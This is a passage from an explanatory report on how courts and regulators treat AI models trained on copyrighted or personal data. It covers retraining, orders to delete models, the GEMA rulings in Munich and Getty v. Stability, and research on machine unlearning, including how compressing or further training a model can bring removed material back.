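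Utsunomiya and colleagues propose saving the parameters frequently during ordinary training. If a source turns out to be unauthorised, the company goes back to the last version saved before training reached that source, and continues without it. This works well for a large collection that the company added late, but badly for a popular lyric. If a single copy appears at a random point, the company repeats half the training on average. With 100 copies at random points, the first appears on average about 1 per cent of the way through, so the company repeats almost all the training.

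### A retrained model can still produce the work

The image model CommonCanvas illustrates the main limit of retraining. Its dataset contained no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, so Bogen and colleagues treat it as an example of what "gold standard" retraining would achieve. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still drew a picture that a court might find substantially similar to the character, which it had apparently learned from holiday photographs.

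If Disney had demanded a takedown, the developer could have replied that it had never trained on the unlicensed images, but Disney would still have had reason to complain. The developer would also have had trouble arguing that the model invented the mouse independently, because the photographs gave the model indirect access to the character.

One picture doesn't show how often this happens, and a developer could also delete the holiday photographs. But it is hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer trying to remove Spiderman by deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model would lose far more than Spiderman.

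The same problem affects text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, this time on a model with about a billion parameters. The researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages before training, and the new model could still complete a significant fraction of them word for word. A retrained model is therefore free of the work only if near copies and quotations are removed too, and a company can't easily promise that for a dataset of trillions of tokens.

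The company might even use retraining as a defence, by training a model without the songwriter's lyric sheet, showing that it still produces the chorus, and arguing that the lyric sheet was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because other copies may have remained in the data, and because two models trained on identical data can give noticeably different answers.

To stop the recitations, the company would have to keep its filter running on the new model as well.

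### Orders to destroy models

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models outright. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook user data it had harvested by deception and any algorithms that came from that data "in whole or in part". *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies this as the first order of its kind and traces the later ones up to January 2025.

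Everalbum, a photo storage company, had to delete face recognition models trained on its users' pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with data it had improperly collected from children. Similar orders followed against the camera maker Ring, the education company Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and others. The Ring order made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible.

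These cases are weak precedents for a general chatbot. Wilf-Townsend thinks the models in cases such as Cambridge Analytica's and Everalbum's were fairly specialised and probably owed much of their value to the unlawful data. The FTC also settles nearly all its privacy cases, and no court had yet ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote.

Supporters of the remedy argue that a company collects data in order to use it, so a company that deletes the data but keeps the model has kept most of what it wanted. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, wrote that such orders show companies that illegal collection is "not worth it". Deleting the model also means courts don't have to put a price on lost privacy, which they find difficult. Utsunomiya and colleagues add that a company may do better by copying first and waiting to be caught if the only penalty is having to delete its files after training.

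Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawfully used 500-word blog post could require the deletion of a large language model. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009 per cent of GPT-4's reported training data. A 300-word lyric would be roughly 3,000 times smaller. Its owner could still threaten to destroy a business worth billions and demand a settlement far larger than the loss.

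Disgorgement normally takes only the profit that came from the wrong. Utsunomiya and colleagues accept this limit when they discuss a company's profits, which makes it hard to justify destroying a whole model over one work. The principle supports paying the songwriter for whatever the lyric contributed, but destroying the model only when unlawfully used material accounts for much of its value.

Wilf-Townsend therefore proposes that a judge first make a rough estimate of that share. If it is large, deletion is probably appropriate. If it is small, the judge should consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law and how much harm deletion would do, including to other businesses that rely on the model. The judge should also ask whether a filter, further training or a fee for each infringing output would be enough.

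Wilf-Townsend compares a developer who acted in good faith to a landowner whose new building slightly crosses the neighbour's boundary. If the intrusion is small and removal would be expensive, courts often let the building stand and make the owner pay. They are less likely to do so when the harm to the neighbour is serious. Likewise, deletion is easier to justify when nothing else can stop a model from producing unlawful copies, so a developer with effective filters has a better defence against deletion.

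This test would favour destroying a small model trained mainly on one singer's recordings. If the company had made that model by further training a general one, it could delete the singer's version and go back to the original. The songwriter with one lyric in a general chatbot would almost certainly fail the first part of the test. Thousands of songwriters suing together would have a better chance, because a court could consider their combined harm.

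Copyright owners have their own legal basis for asking a court to have a model destroyed. Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that people can use to make them. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models under this provision. Even if the newspaper wins its case, the court can refuse this request. It must consider whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. An owner who won such an order could instead sell the developer a licence to keep the model.

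### The pirated files in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 before costs for each of 482,460 listed works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must also destroy the original files and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them.

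The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy any models. One objector asked for that, and Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, destroying those models would not have removed anything derived from the pirated files. Martínez-Olguín did not decide whether an author could demand the destruction of a model trained on those files.

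Under the settlement, copyright owners gave up their claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025. They kept their claims about the output of its models and about anything it did from that date on. An author who accepted payment for the pirated copy can therefore still sue if Claude reproduces a chapter of the book.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that three appeals followed in August. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. The third came from a class member who objected to the payments and to the exclusion of books with unregistered copyrights.

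### Leaving the work out of the next model

Developers replace their models regularly, which makes a compromise possible. The company filters the chorus now, puts the song on an exclusion list, and deletes every copy it can find before the next full training run. It would have paid for that run anyway, so the main extra cost is searching the data.

The FTC accepted something similar from Amazon in 2023. It had accused Amazon of using children's Alexa recordings to train voice recognition and of deceiving parents about deleting them. The order let Amazon keep its existing models but barred it from using deleted recordings to create or improve models.

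The compromise works only if the company trains the next model from scratch, without using text generated by the old one. Otherwise, the lyric may carry over. The old model may also stay in service for years, so a songwriter should ask for a retirement date as well as a filter. Nobody outside the company can easily confirm that it left the song out of the new training data.

The compromise also lets the company keep earning money from the current model in the meantime. A songwriter who objects could ask for payment for that period.

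Judge Lee refused the music publishers' request for an order about future training partly because they couldn't say which songs it would cover. A songwriter who names one song avoids that problem, but the company would still have to keep a copy of the lyric to search for it in each new dataset.

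## Does a model contain the work, and what have courts ordered?

If the songwriter accepts a filter now and a cleaner model later, the old parameters stay in use in the meantime. Whether that is lawful depends partly on whether those parameters count as a copy of the lyric. If they do, the company may be infringing copyright just by storing them, even if no user ever sees a line of the song. Otherwise, the songwriter can still object to the original training and to the chatbot's output, but has no separate claim over the model itself.

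If a model's parameters are a copy of the lyric, a phone maker that installs the model makes another copy, and so does everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

### How much text a model holds

Rights holders and AI developers tend to make opposite general claims in court about whether models store training data. GEMA told the Munich court that models memorise at least 1 per cent of their training data. OpenAI replied that its models store no particular training data and only reflect relationships learned from the whole dataset.

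In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorisation of 200 books, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

Open-weight models suit this kind of research because anyone with the parameters can calculate how likely a passage is without generating it thousands of times. A 50-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of about 87 per cent appears about once in a thousand attempts. Few users would see it, but that rate is far too high to be a coincidence. If each token had a probability of 10 per cent, the passage would appear once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts. Two experts can therefore report very different amounts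 of memorisation in the same model if they set different probability thresholds.

Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama with only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, and the model generated almost the whole book nearly word for word, using a deterministic procedure. A few words can't supply the contents of a novel, so nearly all of that information must come from the model's parameters. This is strong evidence against the idea that the user's prompt creates the text.

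Developers also argue that a model is much too small to contain its training data. That is true of the data as a whole. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of about four bytes each. The model takes up 140 gigabytes and the text 60,000 gigabytes, over 400 times as much. But the model has plenty of room for any one book or song. Even without compression, a 450-kilobyte novel would fill only about 0.0003 per cent of the model's file.

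The evidence on commercial models is harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of the same novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only about 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may have memorised little of the book, or its safeguards may have prevented the researchers from extracting more.

Because of this variation, nobody can infer from the Harry Potter result that a model contains the songwriter's chorus. Researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is the main cause of memorisation, so a hit that appears on hundreds of lyric pages is much more likely to be memorised than an album track that few people have heard. The songwriter would also have to repeat the test for each new model.

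### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA's case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, among them "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) decided it on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA proved memorisation. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics by title, without letting it search the web, and compared the answers with the originals. The court concluded that the matches were too long and complex for such simple questions to have produced them by chance.

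OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers, partly by using custom versions of the chatbot told to act as lyrics experts. To show how a user could do this, OpenAI set the chatbot 13 small puzzles, such as naming another word for "breathless" and multiplying six by six. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the example helped GEMA, because OpenAI's puzzles had supplied the words one at a time, while GEMA's questions contained little more than a title.

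OpenAI also argued, more persuasively, that nearly all the answers were inaccurate. For "36 Grad", the chatbot gave the 25-word chorus correctly and then invented a verse. For "Männer", it got only the first four lines right, which are 15 words in German. The court held that both fragments were original enough for copyright protection. But it also described the lyrics as completely absorbed into the parameters, which those two answers don't show. GEMA blamed the mistakes on the random choice of tokens that follows the model's calculation. According to the judgment, OpenAI's programming interface can report the underlying probabilities, so an expert could have tested that explanation. The missing evidence didn't change the result, because the order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part", but it leaves OpenAI unsure how much of each song it has to remove.

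Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with the help of a device. OpenAI argued that earlier technologies always left an identifiable record of the work, even if in fragments, and that its parameters contained none. The court did not require such a record. An MP3 file contains a copy even though it discards part of the recording, and so do JPEG files, some of which scatter a picture's information throughout the file. The model's ability to generate recognisable versions of the lyrics was enough, and the court did not decide how memorisation works inside the model.

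OpenAI then relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. The court divided model development into collecting the data, training on it, and using the result. It accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes while preparing the data. It held that the exception doesn't cover memorising a song during training, because the copy left in the model serves no further analysis. OpenAI had said that it couldn't prevent memorisation completely, and the court added that if developers can't prevent it, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

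### Two orders and no grace period

The court barred OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in language models and, in a separate order, from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's outputs. It did not fine OpenAI for past conduct, but it can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach of either order. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages, which the parties can calculate from those figures.

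OpenAI argued in its defence that, given the current state of research, nobody could make a model unlearn particular content. It said an order about the model might therefore force it to leave Germany, which would be wholly disproportionate in a case about nine lyrics. It also pointed to the uses of its technology in education, science and research.

German copyright law expressly allows a proportionality defence against orders to destroy or recall copies, but has no such rule for injunctions. LG München I left open whether a general defence exists, because OpenAI had not met the strict conditions for one. The court said that injunctions always cause some hardship and that OpenAI had not shown any special hardship. The public could turn to other providers, and OpenAI could buy a licence. The fact that the lyrics were already free to read elsewhere online did not help OpenAI either.

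OpenAI also asked for at least six months to comply. The court refused because OpenAI had known of the complaint since GEMA's warning letter of 6 November 2024, just over a year earlier. OpenAI estimated that training a new model takes six months, so it could have finished one by then.

The court's reasoning about delay is sound, but it said little about proportionality. It did not compare the cost of a new model with the value of nine lyrics, as Wilf-Townsend would have a judge do before ordering deletion. It also did not ask whether a new model would be free of the lyrics, although stray copies of popular lyrics can remain in the training data. The option of a licence makes the order less drastic but gives GEMA a strong bargaining position, because OpenAI may pay far more than the lyrics are worth to avoid retraining.

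German law lets an infringer who was not at fault pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction that would cause disproportionate harm. OpenAI invoked this rule, but the court found that the company had been at least negligent. A 2021 study with a co-author at OpenAI had already extracted memorised text from GPT-2, one of the company's earlier models. A developer would now struggle to claim that it did not expect memorisation.

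GEMA lost one part of its case, over altered lyrics that the chatbot had attributed to the real songwriters. The court thought the misattribution affected only the songwriters' professional lives, and not seriously enough to violate their personality rights. The order on outputs already prohibited the altered versions.

The judgment is on appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. GEMA can enforce each of the two main orders in the meantime if it puts up €200,000 as security. OpenAI had wanted the amount to reflect its German revenue.

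### *GEMA v. Suno*

The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026). GEMA had prompted Suno with the original lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". At the hearing, the judges played the originals and the recordings Suno had generated, compared them as ordinary listeners with the help of sheet music, and found all six songs recognisable. The generated "Atemlos", for example, had the same tempo and key as the original and almost the same melody in the chorus.

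Suno argued that the lyrics had revealed the melody, because syllables and stresses shape it. The court agreed that words influence where the stresses fall, but found that they don't influence which notes a singer sings, since a composer can set the same text to completely different music. The melody therefore had to come from the model. OpenAI's puzzles had failed the same test, which is how much of the output the user supplied.

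The court used a looser definition of memorisation for music, because audio models are designed to discard fine detail during training, which makes an exact copy hardly conceivable. It required only that the model had absorbed at least part of a song's content, beyond general patterns. Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. The court called this irrelevant because only the six songs mattered, and added that GEMA did not have to explain why the model had memorised them.

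Suno also argued that no device exists for playing parameters. The court treated the music generator as that device. It added that parameters can be a copy even if making the work perceptible takes special knowledge or full access to the model. German scholars disagree about this, and the judgment cites a leading commentary that takes the opposite view.

Under LG München I's judgment, a model can still be subject to copyright when a song is hard to obtain from it. The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available at a time of the user's choosing, because a user might have to repeat a prompt many times. But it held that Suno had infringed a broader right to communicate works to the public.

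Suno listed safeguards that included a filter against entering protected lyrics, limits on artists' names and uploaded audio, and a procedure for reporting infringing outputs. GEMA replied that these were not in place when it sued, and that they addressed only regurgitation, leaving the songs memorised in the model. In analysing the model, the court considered whether the songs are in the parameters and whether someone can make them perceptible. It gave safeguards no weight, so a company that improves its filter does not weaken the case against its model. When Suno objected that entering complete lyrics broke its terms of use, the court called this irrelevant to memorisation.

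The European code of practice didn't help Suno either. Suno argued that the AI Act allows developers to sell models without licences for all their training data, if they publish a summary of the data and have a copyright policy. The court said these duties exist to help rights holders enforce their rights, and quoted the code's statement that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

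The exception for text and data mining also requires lawful access to the works, and Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloading. The exception would therefore not have applied even if the model had memorised nothing.

The orders against Suno go further than those against OpenAI. The court prohibited Suno from storing the songs as parameters in Germany, copying them in the United States to train a music model, offering such a model or a service based on it in Germany, and reproducing altered versions in outputs. Suno faces up to €250,000 for each breach. The order on American training rests on a German rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court. But the judges acknowledged that a state can enforce its rulings abroad only with the other state's consent, so this order may have little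 effect while Suno trains in the United States. The published judgment lists no appeal.

### What would satisfy these orders

A reliable filter could satisfy the orders on outputs, but not those on the model. The same is probably true of refusal training because, although it changes the parameters, someone with full access to them could usually still recover the lyric.

It is harder to say whether a model still contains a work after unlearning. The Munich court found memorisation by asking simple questions, and an unlearned model might pass that test. But the court also said that a copy exists even when only someone with full access to the parameters can reach it. Under that standard, a company defending an unlearned model might have to show that an expert couldn't recover the lyric by studying the model or training it further. The judges didn't have to choose between the two standards, because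 ordinary prompts produced all the songs.

The words "in whole or in part" make the order harder to comply with. A 15-word passage from "Männer" qualified for protection, so a model that had lost most of a lyric might still breach the order if it could reproduce four distinctive lines. The company would have to test short passages as well as whole songs, but reproducing ordinary phrases from a lyric shouldn't count as a breach.

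A model retrained without the songs and their stray copies would comply if nobody could extract the songs from it. If a model still reproduced "Atemlos", it would be hard to defend on the ground that it had learned the song from a fan page.

Retiring the old model isn't enough by itself. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4 in ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, just over six months before the judgment, but the court still saw a risk of repetition. German law presumes this risk after an infringement, and generally only a binding promise backed by a penalty removes it. Suno claimed after the hearing that it no longer kept any parameters on German servers. The court refused to consider this claim because it came too late, and said the claim would not replace such a promise anyway. Moving the servers abroad would also not affect the order against offering the service in Germany.

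A licence would satisfy all the orders, since they prohibit only what a company does without GEMA's consent, and it is the only option that requires no change to the model.

### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The picture agency Getty Images had complained about both training and outputs. It dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by letting people in Britain download the model.

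Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so a downloadable file could qualify, but only if it contained a copy or had once contained one. Stable Diffusion's parameters had never contained a copy, and Getty did not argue that they stored its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Smith rejected this reading of the statute.

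The two courts therefore disagree less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that a chatbot could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs, whereas Smith had no evidence that the model had memorised any particular photograph. Cooper and colleagues' results for books are consistent with both findings, since memorisation depends on the work and the model. A British novelist who could extract a whole book from a model would have a much stronger case than Getty did, though a court would still have to decide whether text spread across parameters is "stored" as British law requires.

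The two rulings have very different consequences for remedies. Under the Munich ruling, a company that blocks the lyrics still has to address the model itself. In London, blocking the prompts helped end the dispute about outputs, and the ruling left Getty with no copyright order against the model. In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

### The questions before other courts

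In *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian press publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025, the Budapest regional court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind the courts of every member state. The Budapest court asked whether showing such text communicates the article to the public, whether training a chatbot involves reproduction, and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it. It also asked whether the provider is responsible when a user's prompt leads to the text.

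The answers could undermine or confirm the treatment of the exception by the Munich court, LG München I, but none of the questions is directly about whether the finished parameters are a copy. GEMA had wanted the court to pause its case against OpenAI and send questions of its own. The court declined because it considered the EU rules clear enough. That confidence looks premature, since the court described German scholars as divided on the point in the same judgment.

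In the United States, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reached the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Ross had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points to train a search tool for lawyers, and the appeal was about whether those summaries were original enough for copyright protection and whether copying them was fair use. The case gives little guidance on whether a language model contains the works it was trained on, because the dispute was about copying for training and Ross's tool retrieved court opinions rather than generating text.

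### Personal data and the right to erasure

The same disagreement exists in data protection law, where a person can use the GDPR's right to erasure against a model only if the model contains their personal data. The right applies when, for example, a company no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. One of its exceptions protects freedom of expression.

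Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models don't contain personal data. In its view, training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, which no longer carry information about an identifiable person. It concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, so nobody can demand erasure from the model, though people keep their rights over the prompts and outputs of the chatbot built around it. The authority also argued that unlawful training doesn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful. It warned against treating a correct answer as proof of storage, because a model can produce a true statement about someone by chance.

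That warning is fair, because a chatbot that guesses a birthday will sometimes be right. But the broader Hamburg thesis, that no language model stores personal data, is hard to reconcile with a model that can reproduce nearly all of a novel. Parameters that can hold a story about Harry Potter can also hold a newspaper article about a real person. The Munich lyrics are a concrete example of the problem, although the court applied copyright law and did not rule on data protection.

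In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities must assess each model case by case. The developer has to show that two risks are insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, even unintentionally. If a developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority can order corrective measures, which may include deleting the model if nothing milder would work.

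This approach fits the technical evidence better because it allows for both models that memorise a great deal and models that memorise almost nothing. It also requires more work from the developer, who has to test the model and keep records of the results.

The two views lead to different remedies for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT accused of murdering two of his sons. On the Hamburg view, he could ask OpenAI to stop or correct the output, but not to erase anything from the model. On the Board's view, an authority would first have to find out what the model held about him. His real home town and the number of his children might have come from training data, and could then be subject to erasure, but the model might have generated the murder story without any source in that data. In that case, deleting the true details might not stop the false story, and Holmen would still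 need a correction or a block.

Applied to a songwriter's leaked home address, the Board's two risks lead to a split much like the one in the Munich orders. A filter on the chatbot can reduce the chance that a query reveals the address, but it can't stop someone who has the parameters from extracting it. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have to remove the address from the model or show that it was never there.

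## Do unlearning and editing remove the material?

To remove an address or a lyric from a finished model, a developer has to meet four conditions. The model must stop reproducing the text. It must also lose the underlying information if the demand covers it, which is the case for a home address but usually not for a lyric. Its answers about everything else should stay the same. The change also has to last after the developer updates the model, a customer adapts it or another complaint arrives.

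Researchers have shown that unlearning can stop a model from copying text. They have much less evidence that it meets the other three conditions.

### TOFU and MUSE

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later tests. One, TOFU, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, make it unlearn some of the authors, and question it again. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers can also compare the model with a second one trained without the authors it was made to unlearn.

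TOFU contains only about 150,000 tokens and tests only answers to questions. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead used real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They took 7-billion-parameter models that had not seen these texts, trained the models on them, and then tried eight unlearning methods.

To measure copying, they gave the model the start of a passage and scored how much its continuation overlapped with the original, from 0 to 100. They scored its answers to questions about the novels the same way. To measure usefulness, they asked about a fan encyclopedia of the series, which the model should still know. The main results for the novels were as follows.

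| Model | Copying of the novels | Knowledge of the novels | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, held close to the original model's predictions on the retain set | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
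| *Who's Harry Potter?* method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The retrained model scores 14.3 for copying because any two English passages share some words, so a score of zero is a bad sign. Gradient ascent and NPO alone stopped the copying by destroying the model. The gentler version of NPO came close to the retrained model's copying score but kept only 60 per cent as much of the knowledge it should have preserved.

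The *Who's Harry Potter?* method seems best suited to a copyright complaint. It reduced copying almost as much as retraining did and left most of the facts in place, as a copyright takedown should. But Lee and colleagues applied it while the model was generating text and left the original parameters unchanged, so this version would not satisfy an order against storing the text in the parameters.

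MUSE also covers a privacy problem. A patient whose medical record a model has unlearned may not want anyone to discover that the record was ever in the training data. The privacy score is

(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

Here AUC is the chance that a statistical test rates a random unlearned text as less familiar to the model than a random text it was not trained on. For news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, which is close to chance. NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set had a privacy score of 105.8 per cent, which implies an AUC of about 0.97. The unlearned articles were identifiable because the test usually rated them as less familiar than articles the model had never been trained on.

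### Larger and repeated requests

Lee and colleagues then increased the amount of news to unlearn from 0.8 million tokens to 3.3 million, and the models became less useful as the amount grew. In a second test, they divided the 3.3 million tokens into four parts and made the models unlearn them one after another. Usefulness again tended to fall sharply as the models unlearned more parts.

These amounts are large for a single complainant. At about 400 tokens per lyric, 0.8 million tokens equal 2,000 songs, so the results don't show what happens when a company unlearns one chorus after another. The results are more relevant to the publishers' second suit against Anthropic, which covers 20,000 songs. Those would come to about 8 million tokens, more than twice the largest amount tested.

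A company could avoid successive runs by going back to the original model each time and unlearning every song on its list at once, but the list would keep growing, and unlearning larger lists also did more damage. Nor can the company always wait to collect requests. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who request erasure under the GDPR 31 days apart, when the company has 30 days to answer each request.

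Other researchers have found the same problem with books. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested removing literary works one after another. Existing methods either did little to reduce infringement or made the model collapse, though the paper's own method achieved a better balance. *MLUBench* (2026) found that performance also declined under continuing requests in models that handle pictures as well as text, and proposed a way to reduce the decline. Results are also hard to compare, because the order of the requests and the overlap between them can affect the outcome. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers report both.

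### OpenUnlearning and later benchmarks

A poor test can also make a model seem to have forgotten something. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) checked 12 measures of forgetting on models whose training they controlled. Thirty models had learned a set of TOFU facts in various formats, and thirty had learned similar material without those facts. A good measure should score every model in the first group higher than every model in the second.

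Word overlap, which MUSE uses to test for copying and knowledge, ranked such pairs correctly 79 per cent of the time. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly, ranked them correctly 92 per cent of the time. It was also the best measure overall once the researchers accounted for how reliable each measure remained after they compressed the models or trained them again on the forgotten facts.

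Dorna and colleagues next compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, with 27 attempts to find good settings for each. They combined forgetting, privacy and usefulness into a score from 0 to 1. The retrained model scored 0.58. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, came close with 0.53 and preserved usefulness completely. Representation misdirection scored 0.52 but lost more than a third of the model's usefulness. Ordinary NPO scored only 0.15, mainly because it made the forgotten facts stand out. Ranking the methods a different way changed their order considerably, so a developer's claim to have used "the best method" is hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

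Progress has continued since then. On MUSE's news articles, *GROM* (2026) reports a combined score of 55.93, against 49.81 for SimNPO. Its privacy score of −3.80 is close to the ideal of zero.

Newer tests also try to close gaps in the old ones. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) used newly generated short stories, because a model can learn about Harry Potter from Wikipedia and social media even if a developer removes the novels. *BLADE* (2026) adds a second language model as a judge, because measuring word overlap can miss a paraphrase of the forgotten text. *K-Bench* (2026) moves the tests to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

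### What compression brings back

Companies often compress models to run them on phones or cheaper chips. Quantisation, a common technique, rounds each parameter to one of 16 values with 4 bits, or one of 256 with 8 bits. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed models that had unlearned the MUSE texts. With unlearning methods designed to preserve usefulness, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after 4-bit compression.

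For the Harry Potter novels, NPO with ordinary training on the retain set reduced the copying score to 0.4. Compressing the unlearned model raised the score to 66.0. The original model scored 85.3 after the same compression, and the retrained model scored 13.6, so most of the copying had returned.

The material returns after 4-bit compression because unlearning changes the parameters very little. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 200. The available 4-bit values are then 25 apart, and the 8-bit values about 1.6 apart. If unlearning moves a parameter from 30 to 33, 4-bit rounding turns both numbers into 25 and undoes the change. 8-bit rounding turns them into 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives. The experiments fit this explanation, since 8-bit compression made little difference.

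The researchers' own remedy makes larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most closely linked to the forget set. It kept the NPO model's copying score at zero after compression, but lowered the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep from 57.0 to 46.1, measured before compression. When they applied the remedy to gradient difference, the model's scores for truthfulness and factual recall dropped almost to zero.

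A phone maker could license a model that had unlearned the songwriter's chorus, compress the model in the usual way, and sell phones that reproduce the song, even though nobody was trying to recover the text.

### What further training brings back

Developers also keep training their models to improve them or adapt them for customers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a model had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. The model reproduced the passage after further training on general descriptions of the characters, even though those descriptions did not contain the passage.

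Yoon and colleagues found that training on new text restores unlearned material more when the two share sentence structure than when they share a subject. Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to shared subject matter. The team made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and then trained it on harmless text. Text about other authors, in sentences structured like the forgotten ones, restored the forgotten names much more reliably than text containing other facts about the same ten authors. With one unlearning method, the names came back completely.

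If the same holds for lyrics, an update that adds other songs could be riskier for the songwriter than one that adds articles about the songwriter's career. But a name is much shorter than a chorus, so the two may not return equally easily. The researchers also found that rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return. Rewording is harder for a lyric than for facts about an author, because the lyric's exact wording is what the company has to remove.

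### Deeb and Roger's test

If forgotten material returns when the new training didn't contain it, the parameters must have kept it in some form. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out to measure how much stays there. They define full removal as

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

*Y* is the answer to a question, θ is the original model's parameters, *U*(θ) is the parameters after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning fully removed the answer, nobody could work out from *U*(θ) which year the training data gave.

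Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model still holds the material, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They chose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then trained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Any improvement on the rest must come from what the model still held, because the training had not supplied those answers.

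"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested gradient difference, representation misdirection and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each method was set so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5 per cent. The models were then given extra training on some of the removed facts and tested on the rest. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same extra training, so most of the information had stayed in the parameters.

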